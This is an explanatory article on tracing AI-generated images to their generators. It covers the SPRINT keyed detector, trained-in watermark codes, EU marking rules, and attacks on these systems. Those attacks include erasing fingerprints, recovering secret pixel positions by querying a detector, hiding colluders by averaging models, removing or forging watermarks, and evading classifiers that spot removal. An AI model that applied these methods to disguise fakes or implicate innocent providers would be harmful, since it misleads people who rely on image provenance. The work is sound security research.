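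Wang20 is a trained network, like the most accurate current methods, so its results are probably the best available guide to how those methods would fare. Livne and colleagues say that existing defences such as adversarial training apply directly to their patch classifier and would be a starting point. Yao's results suggest that adversarial training may not be enough on its own.

### Escaping attribution and escaping detection

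In the Edinburgh study, the methods had to attribute each image to one of 12 generators and could not label it a real photograph. Removal counted as successful if the method chose any of the 11 wrong ones. Attributing a StyleGAN2 image to StyleGAN3 was therefore a success for the attacker, although the answer still implied that the image was AI-made.

The University of Edinburgh statement says that removing the fingerprint makes it "difficult to conclude if an image has been AI generated", but the study did not test this. Yao and Juarez point out that an image can escape attribution and still be recognisable as AI-made, and they leave the comparison to future work. It is therefore unknown how many of their altered images would have passed as photographs.

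Which of the two matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone hiding the use of a banned model only needs the image to be attributed to the wrong generator or to none. To pass off a generated picture as news photography, an attacker needs a detector to classify it as real, and may not care which generator it would otherwise have been traced to.

Yao and Juarez expected a method that withstands attacks on attribution to also withstand attacks on detection, because attribution is the harder task. Yao proved that forgery follows no such general rule, since making an image pass as a photograph can be either harder or easier than making it pass as the work of a particular generator.

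The proof uses a world with only three possible pictures, A, B and C. The attacker's generator always produces A, and the permitted edits can turn A into B but not into C. In the first case, photographs are B half of the time and C the other half, and the generator to be imitated always produces C. The attacker can then pass a picture off as a photograph some of the time but can never imitate the other generator. In the second case, photographs are always C and the other generator always produces B. The attacker can then always imitate the other generator but can never pass a picture off as a photograph.

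Yao's measure of difficulty applies to the best possible detector that sees only the image. Let $P_t$ be the distribution of genuine images from the target, and $Q$ any distribution the attacker can produce by editing. The best detector can guarantee a difference of at most

$$\Delta = \min_Q \mathrm{TV}(P_t, Q)$$

between the average score of genuine images and that of edited ones, with scores from 0 to 1. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no images in common. In the first version of the example, $\Delta$ is 0.5 for photographs and 1 for the other generator. In the second, it is 1 for photographs and 0 for the generator.

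Yao proved that the $\Delta$ for the broad label "AI-made" can't be larger than the average $\Delta$ for the individual generators it covers, weighted by how common their images are. By this measure, getting a real photograph flagged as AI-made is therefore no harder on average than making it look like the work of a particular generator.

The direction of the attack also mattered when Yao attacked a detector based on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of Wang20's network. The attack was made through a substitute detector that used different image features, and it changed each value by up to eight steps. It made 45 of the 117 generated images that the detector had recognised pass as real, but it did not make any of 122 real photographs pass as AI-made.

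Detection can therefore fail under attack as well. *RAID* (2025), a set of AI-generated images deliberately altered to test detectors, relies on the fact that alterations designed against some detectors often fool others too, especially those with a similar architecture. An attacker who wants to hide both the generator and the use of AI has to defeat both attribution and detection, but either can fail while the other still works.

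## Keeping the detector secret: the SPRINT scheme

Attacks on public attribution methods work so well because attackers can obtain the detector or train a close substitute. Yao and Juarez designed SPRINT (Secret Pixel Reconstruction fingerprINTing) to prevent both. They first posted it in August 2025 as AuthPrint and have since revised it. SPRINT is a keyed detector, meaning it depends on a secret only the verifier holds. The fingerprint is still passive. The verifier needs images from each generator, but no access to its inner workings and no help from its developer.

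### Predicting secret pixels

To enrol a generator, the verifier feeds a master secret and the generator's name into a standard keyed hash function, HMAC-SHA256, which returns a separate key for that generator. This key selects the 32 colour values that the detector will check, out of the 196,608 in a 256-by-256-pixel image. There are about $10^{134}$ ways to choose them. The verifier then trains a neural network on the generator's images to predict those 32 values from the whole image.

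The network in AuthPrint predicted numbers that were already in its input. Before predicting them, it averaged its internal features over the whole picture, which loses most of the information about what was where. So it probably couldn't just copy the values, and had to estimate them from what it had learned about that generator's images. Those estimates should be worse for images from another generator.

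Let $s_{j,1},\dots,s_{j,32}$ be the secret positions for generator $j$, and let $R_j(x)_i$ be its network's prediction for the $i$-th of them in image $x$. The error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual values:

$$e_j(x)=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\left(R_j(x)_i-x_{s_{j,i}}\right)^2$$

The verifier calculates this error for every enrolled generator and attributes the image to the one with the lowest error. Here is an invented example with three generators and only three secret positions each. The image is the same in every row, but the actual values differ because each generator has its own positions.

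| Generator | Actual values | Predicted values | Differences | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 120, 60, 200 | 123, 58, 199 | +3, −2, −1 | 4.7 |
| B | 90, 150, 180 | 100, 146, 172 | +10, −4, −8 | 60.0 |
| C | 210, 40, 130 | 195, 50, 135 | −15, +10, +5 | 116.7 |

The verifier names generator A. An attacker who knew A's three positions could move each value six steps away from its prediction. If the predictions stay the same, the differences grow to 9, 8 and 7, the error rises to 64.7, and the verifier names B instead. An attacker who doesn't know the positions could randomly move every value in the image up or down six steps. But this adds 36 to each generator's expected error, so A's would still be the lowest.

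### Attacks with a guessed key

Yao and Juarez assume that the attacker knows everything about the method except the secret key. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if only the key is private. The attacker also has images from all the generators on the list, and can choose a key at random, train a complete detector with it and attack that detector. However, only about one guessed key in 190 would share even a single position with the real one.

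SPRINT identified the right source for 99.17% of unaltered images from the 12 face generators in the earlier attack study, and for 98.83% of those from the six closely related versions of StyleGAN2. Attacks with guessed keys removed 0.54% of these correct attributions in the first test and 0.83% in the second, and forgery succeeded about 1% of the time or less. About 98% of all images remained traceable in both tests. Wang20 was almost as accurate on unaltered images in Yao and Juarez's earlier study, but it kept only 21% of images traceable under the substitute attack, even though the attacker was allowed only half as much change per pixel.

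They had tried a different attack on AuthPrint. The attacker trained an ordinary image classifier to tell two versions of StyleGAN2 apart, then used it to make images from one version pass as the other's. The attack fooled two public detectors every time, after an average of 13 steps or fewer, but never fooled AuthPrint in up to 500 steps.

An attack using a guessed key might still work. All the networks process the same picture, so a change that disrupts features they share could raise the error whatever the key. An attacker could search for such a change by training networks with many different keys and attacking them all at once. On a closed list, the change would also have to worsen the true generator's predictions more than its rivals'.

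Yao and Juarez also tested removal when part of the secret leaks. Removal succeeded 1.2% of the time when the attacker knew 8 of the 32 positions, 16.4% with 16 and 68.9% with all 32. A small leak is therefore tolerable, but a leak of half the positions is serious. Nearly a third of the attacks failed even when the attacker knew every position, presumably because the attacker still lacked the verifier's trained network.

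AuthPrint also kept the order of the positions secret, as a supposed second line of defence. There are about $10^{35}$ ways to order 32 positions. SPRINT sorts the positions, so anyone who learns them also knows their order. Sorting them probably makes little difference, because an attacker who has the positions can train a network to predict the values in any order and get the same average error.

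### Hiding features and hiding the task

Forensic researchers had tried secret keys before. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) proposed a detector for edited images that uses a secret random selection from a large, public set of measurements. *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (2019) extended the idea to features from a neural network.

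A simple case of the statistical model that Chen and colleagues use shows how much protection this gives. Suppose 400 independent measurements each average 0.3 standard deviations above zero for edited images and 0.3 below for originals. A detector that adds up all 400 separates the two groups very well, since the total for edited images averages $0.3\sqrt{400}=6$ standard deviations above zero. If the detector adds up only a secret selection of 100, the average is 3 standard deviations above zero, and the error rate is still only about 0.1%.

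An attacker who doesn't know the selection can lower all 400 measurements equally until they total zero. The secret 100 are then equally likely to total more or less than zero, so the attack works half the time. But lowering the measurements by twice as much would fool the secret detector about 99.9% of the time. The key forces the attacker to make larger changes to the image, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that attacks on their detector had to be considerably stronger. It doesn't stop an attacker who can accept those changes.

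In a similar control, Yao and Juarez hid part of a public method's fingerprint, but this did not protect the method. The hidden features still serve the same public task of telling the generators apart, so an attack on the visible features tends to affect the hidden ones too. In SPRINT, a different key gives the network different values to predict, so an attack on one set of predictions is much less likely to work on another.

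### Auditing one checkpoint

SPRINT can also verify a claim about where images come from, such as a provider's claim that it is still serving the audited checkpoint. The auditor trains a network only on images from that checkpoint, then uses more images from it to set the highest acceptable error. The auditor doesn't need to know what the provider might substitute.

Yao and Juarez tested this on the six versions of StyleGAN2, treating each in turn as the audited one. The average AUROC was 0.993. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the audited version's images, the detector also accepted 2.2% of images from the other versions. Some pairs of versions were harder to tell apart than others.

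Whether 2.2% is low enough depends on how many of the tested images are genuine. If $\pi$ is the share of genuine images, $T$ the share of those that the detector accepts and $F$ the false acceptance rate, the share of accepted images that are genuine is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images are genuine. The detector accepts 95 of them, along with 2.2% of the other 9,900, or about 218. Only 95 of the 313 accepted images, about 30%, are genuine. If half of the 10,000 images were genuine, about 98% of the accepted images would be genuine. For that share to reach 95% when only 1 image in 100 is genuine, the false acceptance rate would have to fall to about 0.05%.

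This is a serious problem for an investigator with a single image from the internet, but a much less serious one for an auditor, who can collect many images from the same service. If the provider still uses the audited checkpoint, about 5% of its images will fail the test, compared with about 98% if it has switched. Suppose the auditor tests ten images and concludes that the provider has switched if at least six fail. If errors on different images are independent, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most about 3 in a million, whether or not the provider has switched. A provider that switches for only some requests would be harder to catch.

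The StyleGAN2 results may not carry over to today's latent diffusion models, because different checkpoints often share a decoder. Wang and colleagues tried to tell apart three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with identical decoders, using a method that relies on decoder traces. Its AUROCs for the three pairs were only 0.50 to 0.77. The method used reference images from only one version in each pair, as an auditor would have to if they didn't know what the provider might substitute. SPRINT doesn't rely specifically on the decoder, so it might do better, but Yao and Juarez have not reported testing it on models that share one.

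Providers can also cut costs by compressing a model. AuthPrint detected almost every image from a StyleGAN2 generator after Yao and Juarez removed 62.5% of its weights. It often missed the change when they stored each weight in six bits, although this made the images much worse. This is an important weakness for an auditor because storing weights in fewer bits is a common way to save money.

### Attackers who can query the detector

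Yao and Juarez ran all their attacks offline, without feedback from the real detector, and Chen and colleagues also assumed that attackers had no such feedback. AuthPrint's design, however, included an online service where any user could submit an image and receive a verdict. Such a service is useful because a provider might recognise the auditor's requests and serve them the audited checkpoint, whereas users can submit the images they actually received. Wang and colleagues point out that the California AI Transparency Act requires certain providers to offer public detection tools, although that duty doesn't cover an independent verifier.

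A dishonest provider could use the service to test whether altered images from its cheaper model pass as genuine. An attacker attempting removal can try one change after another until the service rejects the image. Random noise might even be enough. In the three-generator example, moving every value by six steps raised A's expected error from 4.7 to 40.7 without changing the ranking. But a verifier that tested only A, with an error limit of 20, would reject the image. A change that raises all errors equally doesn't affect the ranking in a closed list, but it can make a test of one claimed source fail. In the revised paper, Yao and Juarez tested claimed-source verification only against substituted checkpoints, not against altered images.

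An attacker could also use the service to find the secret positions. Starting with an image that the service accepts, the attacker overwrites a group of values and checks whether the service now rejects the image. In an example with typical settings, Yao and Juarez calculated that overwriting two secret values would be enough to cause a rejection. They compared the search to group testing, in which a laboratory finds a few infected samples by testing mixtures of many. They estimated that the search would take on the order of 100,000 queries, which they considered impractical if the verifier limits queries per account.

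That estimate comes from an upper bound for an attacker who plans every query in advance, so fewer queries may be enough. Identifying 32 positions out of 196,608 takes about 445 bits of information, and each verdict provides at most one bit, so an attacker needs at least a few hundred queries. One who uses each answer to choose the next query might need far fewer than 100,000. Query limits per account also achieve little if the attacker can open many accounts.

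### Prompts, costs and outside tests

The revised paper covers only pictures of faces and at most 12 generators. Yao and Juarez recommend SPRINT for audits of a limited pool of generators that the verifier can query, and consider it less suitable for tracing images from the open internet.

The AuthPrint experiments suggest that varied pictures are a problem. Yao and Juarez trained a network on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and tested whether it would reject images from five earlier versions. They set the threshold to accept 95% of genuine images.

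| Prompts | False acceptance rate |
| --- | --- |
| Varied prompts from real users | Above 80% |
| Varied prompts about people | Below 65% |
| Simple prompts such as "a man" or "a child" | About 10% |
| One detailed prompt for a Japanese café | Below 5% |

With varied prompts, the method was hardly better than accepting images at random. An auditor can avoid this problem by always using the same prompt, but an investigator can't choose the prompt behind an image found online. Larger networks and more training images improved the results, so part of the problem may be a lack of computing power. The revised method might also do better, but Yao and Juarez have not reported testing it on text-to-image models.

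The computing time needed for enrolment also makes a long list hard to build. The largest network for Stable Diffusion took about 240 hours to train on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. At that rate, enrolling 100,000 checkpoints would take 24 million GPU-hours. The verifier would also have to run every test image through all 100,000 networks.

Nobody outside the Edinburgh group appears to have published a test of SPRINT. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose verification method also depends on information the attacker may not have, in this case statistics from reference images. They compress and reconstruct an image twice with the target generator's encoder and decoder, record how the changes differ between frequencies, and compare this profile with the statistics. The encoder and decoder are public, but the auditor can keep the statistics private.

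In tests of SPRINT, the attacker could change each value by up to eight brightness steps. When the attacker knew how the method worked but not the statistics, the AUROC fell only from 0.9999 to 0.946. When the attacker also had the statistics, a one-step change lowered it to 0.31. A score below 0.5 means that the altered images usually looked less like the target generator's work than images from other generators did.

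This supports the idea that hiding part of a detector can make a large difference. But the statistics are a much weaker secret than SPRINT's key, because anyone who can run the same generators could make their own images and get similar numbers. Wang and colleagues calculated the statistics from only 100 images per source for each type of processing. They did not test an attacker who estimates the statistics from their own images, or one who can query the detector.

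### Secrecy in court

If a prosecutor presents a SPRINT match as evidence, the defence will want its own expert to examine the detector, but handing over the positions and the trained network reveals the secrets that protect the detector. Yao and Juarez acknowledge that a leaked key compromises the detector for that generator, and a leaked master secret compromises the whole system.

A proposed Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence would hold machine-generated evidence to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI Generated Courtroom Evidence* explains that the party offering the evidence would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the facts. It is hard to see how the other side could challenge whether the methods were applied reliably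 without access to the detector.

The rule is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Furman wrote in the May 2026 *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee had revised the proposal but did not yet recommend action. In June, the committee above it sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In the meantime, a party would probably present a SPRINT match through an expert witness, whom the other side can cross-examine about the method.

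Yao and Juarez could answer that only the key is secret. The method is public and they are preparing their code for release, so a defence expert could train a detector with a new key and measure its error rates. That would test the method, but it wouldn't show whether the verifier had properly trained the detector used in the case. An outside auditor could test that detector on images of known origin without seeing the key. With 1,000 images from other sources, the auditor could measure a false acceptance rate of 2.2% to within about one percentage point.

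Disclosing everything may be a better solution in a criminal case. By the time of the trial, the image is in evidence and nobody can alter it, so revealing the key can only help people who make other images later. The verifier could train a new detector for each case, hand it over to the defence and never use it again. A camera's owner can't replace a leaked fingerprint in this way. Each generator has its own key, so the verifier can also reveal one without revealing the others or the master secret.

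If a new key were used for each case, a dishonest verifier could try many keys and present only the one that gives the desired answer. If each key had an independent 2.2% chance of falsely accepting an image, trying 50 keys would produce at least one false match about two times in three. Results for the same image are unlikely to be fully independent, but the risk remains. To prevent this, the verifier could publish a cryptographic hash of the key and the trained network before receiving the image. The hash would reveal neither, but the defence could use it later to check that the verifier had not swapped them.

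For detectors that have to stay in use for years, such as one that monitors a provider's service, Yao and Juarez suggest combining their method with zero-knowledge proofs. These can show that a computation followed the stated rules without revealing its secret inputs, so the verifier could prove that a particular score came from the detector that matches the published hash. Such proofs are still slow for large neural networks, and they can't show that the detector is accurate.

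A new key also requires a new set of training images. These are easy to produce while the generator is available, but the provider may have withdrawn it by the time a case comes to court. The verifier would then need enough images stored in advance. For StyleGAN2, Yao and Juarez trained AuthPrint on 96 million images, which would take up about 19 terabytes without compression.

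## Marks embedded on purpose, and the traces left by erasing them

SPRINT's detector is secret, but it still depends on patterns that a generator leaves by accident. A developer can also embed a pattern on purpose. Yu and Fritz, who had helped train the 2018 classifier for GAN images, turned to this approach because they expected accidental patterns to fade as generators improved. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020) hid a code in a generator's training images and found that the generator reproduced it in the images it made. They call the code an artificial fingerprint, although it is a watermark.

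### A code in the training data

The code is a string of 100 bits, each 0 or 1. Two neural networks learn to handle it together. The encoder $E$ hides a code $w$ in a picture $x$, and the decoder $D$ tries to read it back. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{code}}\big(D(E(x,w)),\,w\big)+\lambda\,\lVert E(x,w)-x\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the decoder misreads bits, and the second when the encoder changes the picture too much. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The developer then picks one code, hides it in every training image and trains the generator as usual. The generator learns to reproduce the hidden pattern, much as diffusion models trained on compressed photographs learned to reproduce the JPEG grid.

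The decoder read 98% or 99% of the bits correctly in images from most of the generators, including StyleGAN2 and BigGAN. The lowest figure was 93%, for a ProGAN that generated images of bedrooms. Data hidden with two older, hand-designed methods did not carry over to the generator, and the decoder read only 51% and 53% of those bits correctly.

Because the decoder makes some mistakes, the developer accepts a match when enough bits agree. If an image does not contain the code and the decoder's output for it is random, the chance that at least $k$ of $n$ bits agree is

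$$P=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,0.5^{\,n}$$

If a match requires at least 75 of 100 bits to agree, the calculated false-match rate is about 3 in 10 million. This calculation assumes that unmarked images produce random bits. The Gaussian model for cameras also relied on an assumption, and it predicted far too few false matches. Yu and colleagues found no errors among 4,000 real and 4,000 generated images, which supports the assumption about random bits, but a test of that size can't confirm a rate that low.

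In another test, the codes identified the right one of several generators every time. The 2018 classifier's accuracy was only 17% to 60%, because the test included generators that were not in its training data. A code avoids this problem because the decoder doesn't need any information about the generator.

At the 75-bit threshold, the code survived JPEG compression down to quality 50 and cropping from 128 to 86 pixels across. Random changes to the generator's weights ruined the images before they destroyed the code. Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains a network to erase the code. They argued that this training would require pairs of images with and without the code, and that nobody can make such pairs while the encoder is secret.

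### One code for each user

Giving a second customer a different code this way means marking the training images again and training another generator. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, put the code into the image decoder of a latent diffusion model instead. (Two of them, Piva and Tondi, also worked on the camera studies described earlier.)

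They add a small module near the end of this decoder. If $F$ is the picture data that reaches the module, its output is

$$F'=\mathrm{Conv}_2\big(\gamma(m)\cdot \mathrm{Conv}_1(F)+\beta(m)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Conv}_1$ and $\mathrm{Conv}_2$ are ordinary network layers and $m$ is the user's 48-bit code. Two small networks convert the code into the scaling factors $\gamma$ and the shifts $\beta$, one of each for every channel of the data. The developer trains all of this once, using random codes, together with a network that reads the code from finished images. After that, making a copy for a new user only requires calculating a new $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

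The reader recovered about 99.5% of the bits. Fei and colleagues accept a match if at least 41 of the 48 bits agree, a threshold that passed all 32,000 genuine comparisons and none of about a million wrong ones. In a simulation with 10,000 users, they traced nearly every image to the right user and rejected nearly all images from unmarked models, which makes this open-set attribution.

They estimate that 48 bits could serve about 20 million users. The 41-bit threshold would be too lenient for a search at that scale. By the formula above, a random string has about a 3 in 10 million chance of matching any one code, so an unmarked image would match about six of the 20 million users. Searching a large camera database has the same problem. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more edited images, so a longer code may be better.

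Editing causes some bits to be misread. The reader got 90.5% of them right after cropping and 92.0% after JPEG compression. If errors on different bits were independent, about 92% of the cropped images and 97% of the compressed ones would still reach the 41-bit threshold. Compression by neural networks could reduce the share of correct bits to 75%, well below the threshold, though it also lowered image quality by more than 3 dB.

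### When the user has the model

Users who have a copy of a model can change its weights, whereas photographers can't redesign their camera's sensor. After 10,000 steps of further training, more than 90% of the code's bits were still correct. The table shows the effect of more drastic changes. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far a collection of generated images is from real ones, and lower is better.

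| Change to the model | Bits that match the user's code | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.6% | 24 |
| Removing the module | 51% | 185 |
| Resetting the module to random values | 50% | 96 |
| Averaging two users' models, without protection | 75% | 24 |
| Averaging two users' models, with protection | 76% | 80 |

Averaging is a collusion attack, in which users merge their copies of the model to hide who they are. Two random codes agree on about half of their bits. Where they differ, the merged model is about equally likely to produce either value, which adds another 25%. Each user's code therefore matches on about 75% of the bits, or 36 out of 48, which is too few to count as a match. The same attack worked on the four earlier methods that Fei and colleagues tested, and the merged models still made good pictures.

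Their protection gives each user a differently arranged copy of the same calculation. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in turn. User A's are 2 and 3, and user B's are −2 and −3. Both copies multiply the signal by 6, but averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged model always outputs 0. The real scheme flips signs, rescales weights and shuffles channels. It makes the merged model useless but doesn't identify the colluders, whose codes still match on only about 75% of the bits.

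The tests cover merging models, but the protection might not stop users from merging pictures. Each copy makes the same picture apart from the mark, so two users could in principle generate it separately and average the results. A user might also replace the entire marked decoder with a compatible unmarked one, which is public for Stable Diffusion 2. The tests that remove or reset the module do not cover this. A provider is therefore much safer running the model on its own servers and giving users only the images.

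### What a code adds to the camera precedent

A separate code for each user links an image to a single copy of the model, as PRNU links a photograph to a single camera. The match doesn't show who was using that copy, which may have leaked. The verifier knows which signal to look for and needs no enrolment images. The developer can also issue a new code after a leak, and can keep the encoder and reader secret, much as SPRINT keeps its pixel positions secret.

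Embedding a code requires the provider's cooperation, whereas a camera leaves PRNU whether or not its manufacturer wants it to. Nobody can add a code to copies of a model that people have already downloaded. An image without a code may therefore be a photograph, the work of an unmarked generator, or a marked image from which someone has erased the code.

### Missed and false detections

A mark has to be faint to be invisible, and Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* that this makes it vulnerable to removal. They consider an attacker who adds random noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. If a marked and an unmarked picture differ very little, enough noise makes them almost impossible to tell apart, and denoising cannot restore the difference.

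Let $e_{\text{miss}}$ be the share of marked images that the detector misses after this treatment, and $e_{\text{false}}$ the share of unmarked images that it wrongly accepts. Slightly rearranged, the theorem is

$$e_{\text{miss}}+e_{\text{false}}\;\ge\;1-\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise relative to the picture, and erf is the Gauss error function. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average change that would turn the collection of unmarked images into the collection of marked ones. If $\sigma$ equals $W$, the two error rates add up to at least 62%, compared with 100% for a detector that guesses. At half that noise strength the minimum is 32%, and at a tenth it is practically zero.

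The limit is therefore only meaningful for marks that change images very little. The theorem doesn't guarantee that attacked images will still look good, since that depends on the denoiser. Both error rates are for attacked images, marked and unmarked, so a detector could miss every attacked image and still never flag an ordinary photograph. The theorem also leaves open whether anyone could tell that an image had been attacked.

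In experiments on 100 images and their marked copies, the attack reduced the AUROC of several subtle watermarks to below 0.65. It did not work against Tree-Ring, a watermark that changes the picture much more. Saberi and colleagues defeated Tree-Ring by training a substitute detector on marked and unmarked images, then changing each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255. This second attack worked on StegaStamp, another strong watermark, only when the changes reached 12 steps, which may be visible. Training the substitute did not require matching pairs of images, so keeping the encoder secret offers less protection than Yu and colleagues had hoped.

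They also made detectors accept unmarked pictures by blending in a marked image of pure noise. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) reports copying a watermark from a single marked image onto another picture. A forger could use this to implicate a provider, or a particular user if the mark contains a code identifying that user.

Saberi and colleagues concluded that a robust watermark was hard to design but not necessarily impossible. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024) later proved that an attacker can remove even strong marks if they can make small random edits and check that the quality has not dropped. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) explain this result in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, and Ateniese also co-wrote the proof. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) argues that marks may be lost even without an attacker, because ordinary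 editing with diffusion models already weakens watermarks that were meant to survive editing.

Removal is less reliable in practice than the theory might suggest. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested a tool that adds noise to an image and then removes the noise. On 186 images with a newer kind of watermark, it erased the mark from only 2.

### Erasing a mark leaves a trace

Most studies of removal count an attack as successful if the detector no longer finds the watermark and the picture still looks good. Goonatilake and Ateniese point out that this is not enough for someone who wants to pass off a generated image as ordinary, because the removal itself may be recognisable. In a study first posted in May 2026, they tested six removal tools. Some adjust the pixels directly, while others rebuild all or part of the picture with a generative model.

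For three of the tools, Goonatilake and Ateniese started with about 158,000 photographs, artworks and generated images. They ran half of them through the tool and left the other half alone. They also applied everyday edits such as cropping, blurring or JPEG compression to some images from both halves, so that a detector could not succeed just by noticing those edits. They had to use smaller or different collections for the other three tools. They then trained a separate ResNet-50 classifier to recognise each tool's output and set its threshold to allow about 1% false alarms.

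Each classifier detected at least 99% of its tool's output in new images. A single classifier for all six tools detected 97.6%. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the separate classifiers detected 94% to nearly 100%, but the single classifier detected 82%.

They also ran 750 marked images through five of the tools, 150 through each. The tools removed the mark from 547 images and kept 520 acceptably close to the original. The classifier failed to detect processing in only one image, which also passed the other two tests. The tools left detectable traces even though the limit for closeness was loose, an LPIPS of 0.35 compared with 0.05 in the Edinburgh attacks on passive fingerprints.

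File formats don't explain the result. For one tool, a classifier given only file sizes had an AUROC of 0.77, because processed images took up more space. Saving every image as an uncompressed bitmap reduced this to 0.50, the level of chance, but did not change the main classifier's performance.

Compression is a more serious problem. The table shows how many images from one tool the classifier still caught after JPEG compression.

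| JPEG quality | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 96.6% | 91.9% |
| 85 | 93.3% | 27.8% |
| 75 | 74.5% | About 28% |

The results for untouched files are therefore probably too optimistic for images found online. Goonatilake and Ateniese suggest training on images with the expected level of compression, but they have not tested this.

The classifiers were also trained on examples of the tool they had to recognise, so the study doesn't show that they would recognise an unfamiliar one. *RemTraceNet* (2026) extends the approach to 23 removal procedures and ten watermark configurations, but it also trains its detector for a particular known procedure. Earlier that year, *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) had reported no obvious, consistent artefacts after removal and called detecting removal an open problem. The later results suggest that removal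 does leave traces, but that finding them requires a trained network.

An attacker can respond by targeting the classifier. Goonatilake and Ateniese made small calculated changes to one tool's images and got 99.97% of them past it. A new classifier trained on the altered images then separated them perfectly from ordinary ones (AUROC 1.000). The defender can therefore catch up, but only after obtaining examples of the new attack.

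In theory, a mark can be erased without leaving a trace. Suppose every picture consists of content that must stay the same and fine detail that can vary, and that the mark is only in the detail. A perfect remover would keep the content and replace the detail with a random sample of what occurs in unmarked pictures. Goonatilake and Ateniese proved that its output would be statistically identical to unmarked images, but nobody knows how to build such a remover for real generators. Cropping and resizing may still be enough to remove some watermarks, and millions of people crop and resize images for innocent reasons.

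### What the trace proves

Like the triangle test for copied camera fingerprints, this method uses the traces an attack leaves behind as evidence of the attack. The trace is in effect a passive fingerprint of the removal tool. A simple classifier could tell which of the six tools had processed an image, or that none had, with 97% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the seven groups). This may have been easier because some of the tools had processed different collections of pictures.

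Many of the processed images in the classifier's training data had never contained a watermark, and some were ordinary photographs, so it recognises the processing regardless of what the image was before. A match is evidence that someone ran the image through this tool or a similar one. It doesn't establish that the image was AI-generated, which generator made it, or who was responsible.

Harmless processing might also leave similar traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested lighter, benign versions of the operations used by five of the tools, and the classifiers wrongly flagged 0.4% to 4.0% of those images. They did not test harmless edits as strong as the removal, such as retouching a holiday photograph with a diffusion model.

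As with SPRINT, most matches can be false when genuine cases are rare. If only 1 in 1,000 images had been through a removal tool, and a classifier caught 99% of them with 1% false alarms, only about 9% of the images it flagged would have been through one. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore recommend using the scores to screen images, not to prove malicious removal or an image's origin. A high score might give an investigator reason to look for the original file or account records.

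### The European rules

The European Commission explains that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark the output of generative systems in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", so the law doesn't demand a mark that nobody can remove. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

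About 190 companies and organisations had signed the voluntary code of practice by the end of July, and they can rely on its measures to show that they comply. Providers that use other methods must show the authorities that these are adequate. According to PLMJ's *Informative Note*, a law firm's summary of the code, the watermark should be difficult to remove, and the code recommends building it into the model. The summary describes the optional "fingerprinting" database as better suited to audio and visual content.

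These rules are about whether content is AI-generated. The code's signed metadata, for example, must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. A provider could apparently comply by using the same watermark for all its users, which would reveal the use of AI but could not link an image to an account.
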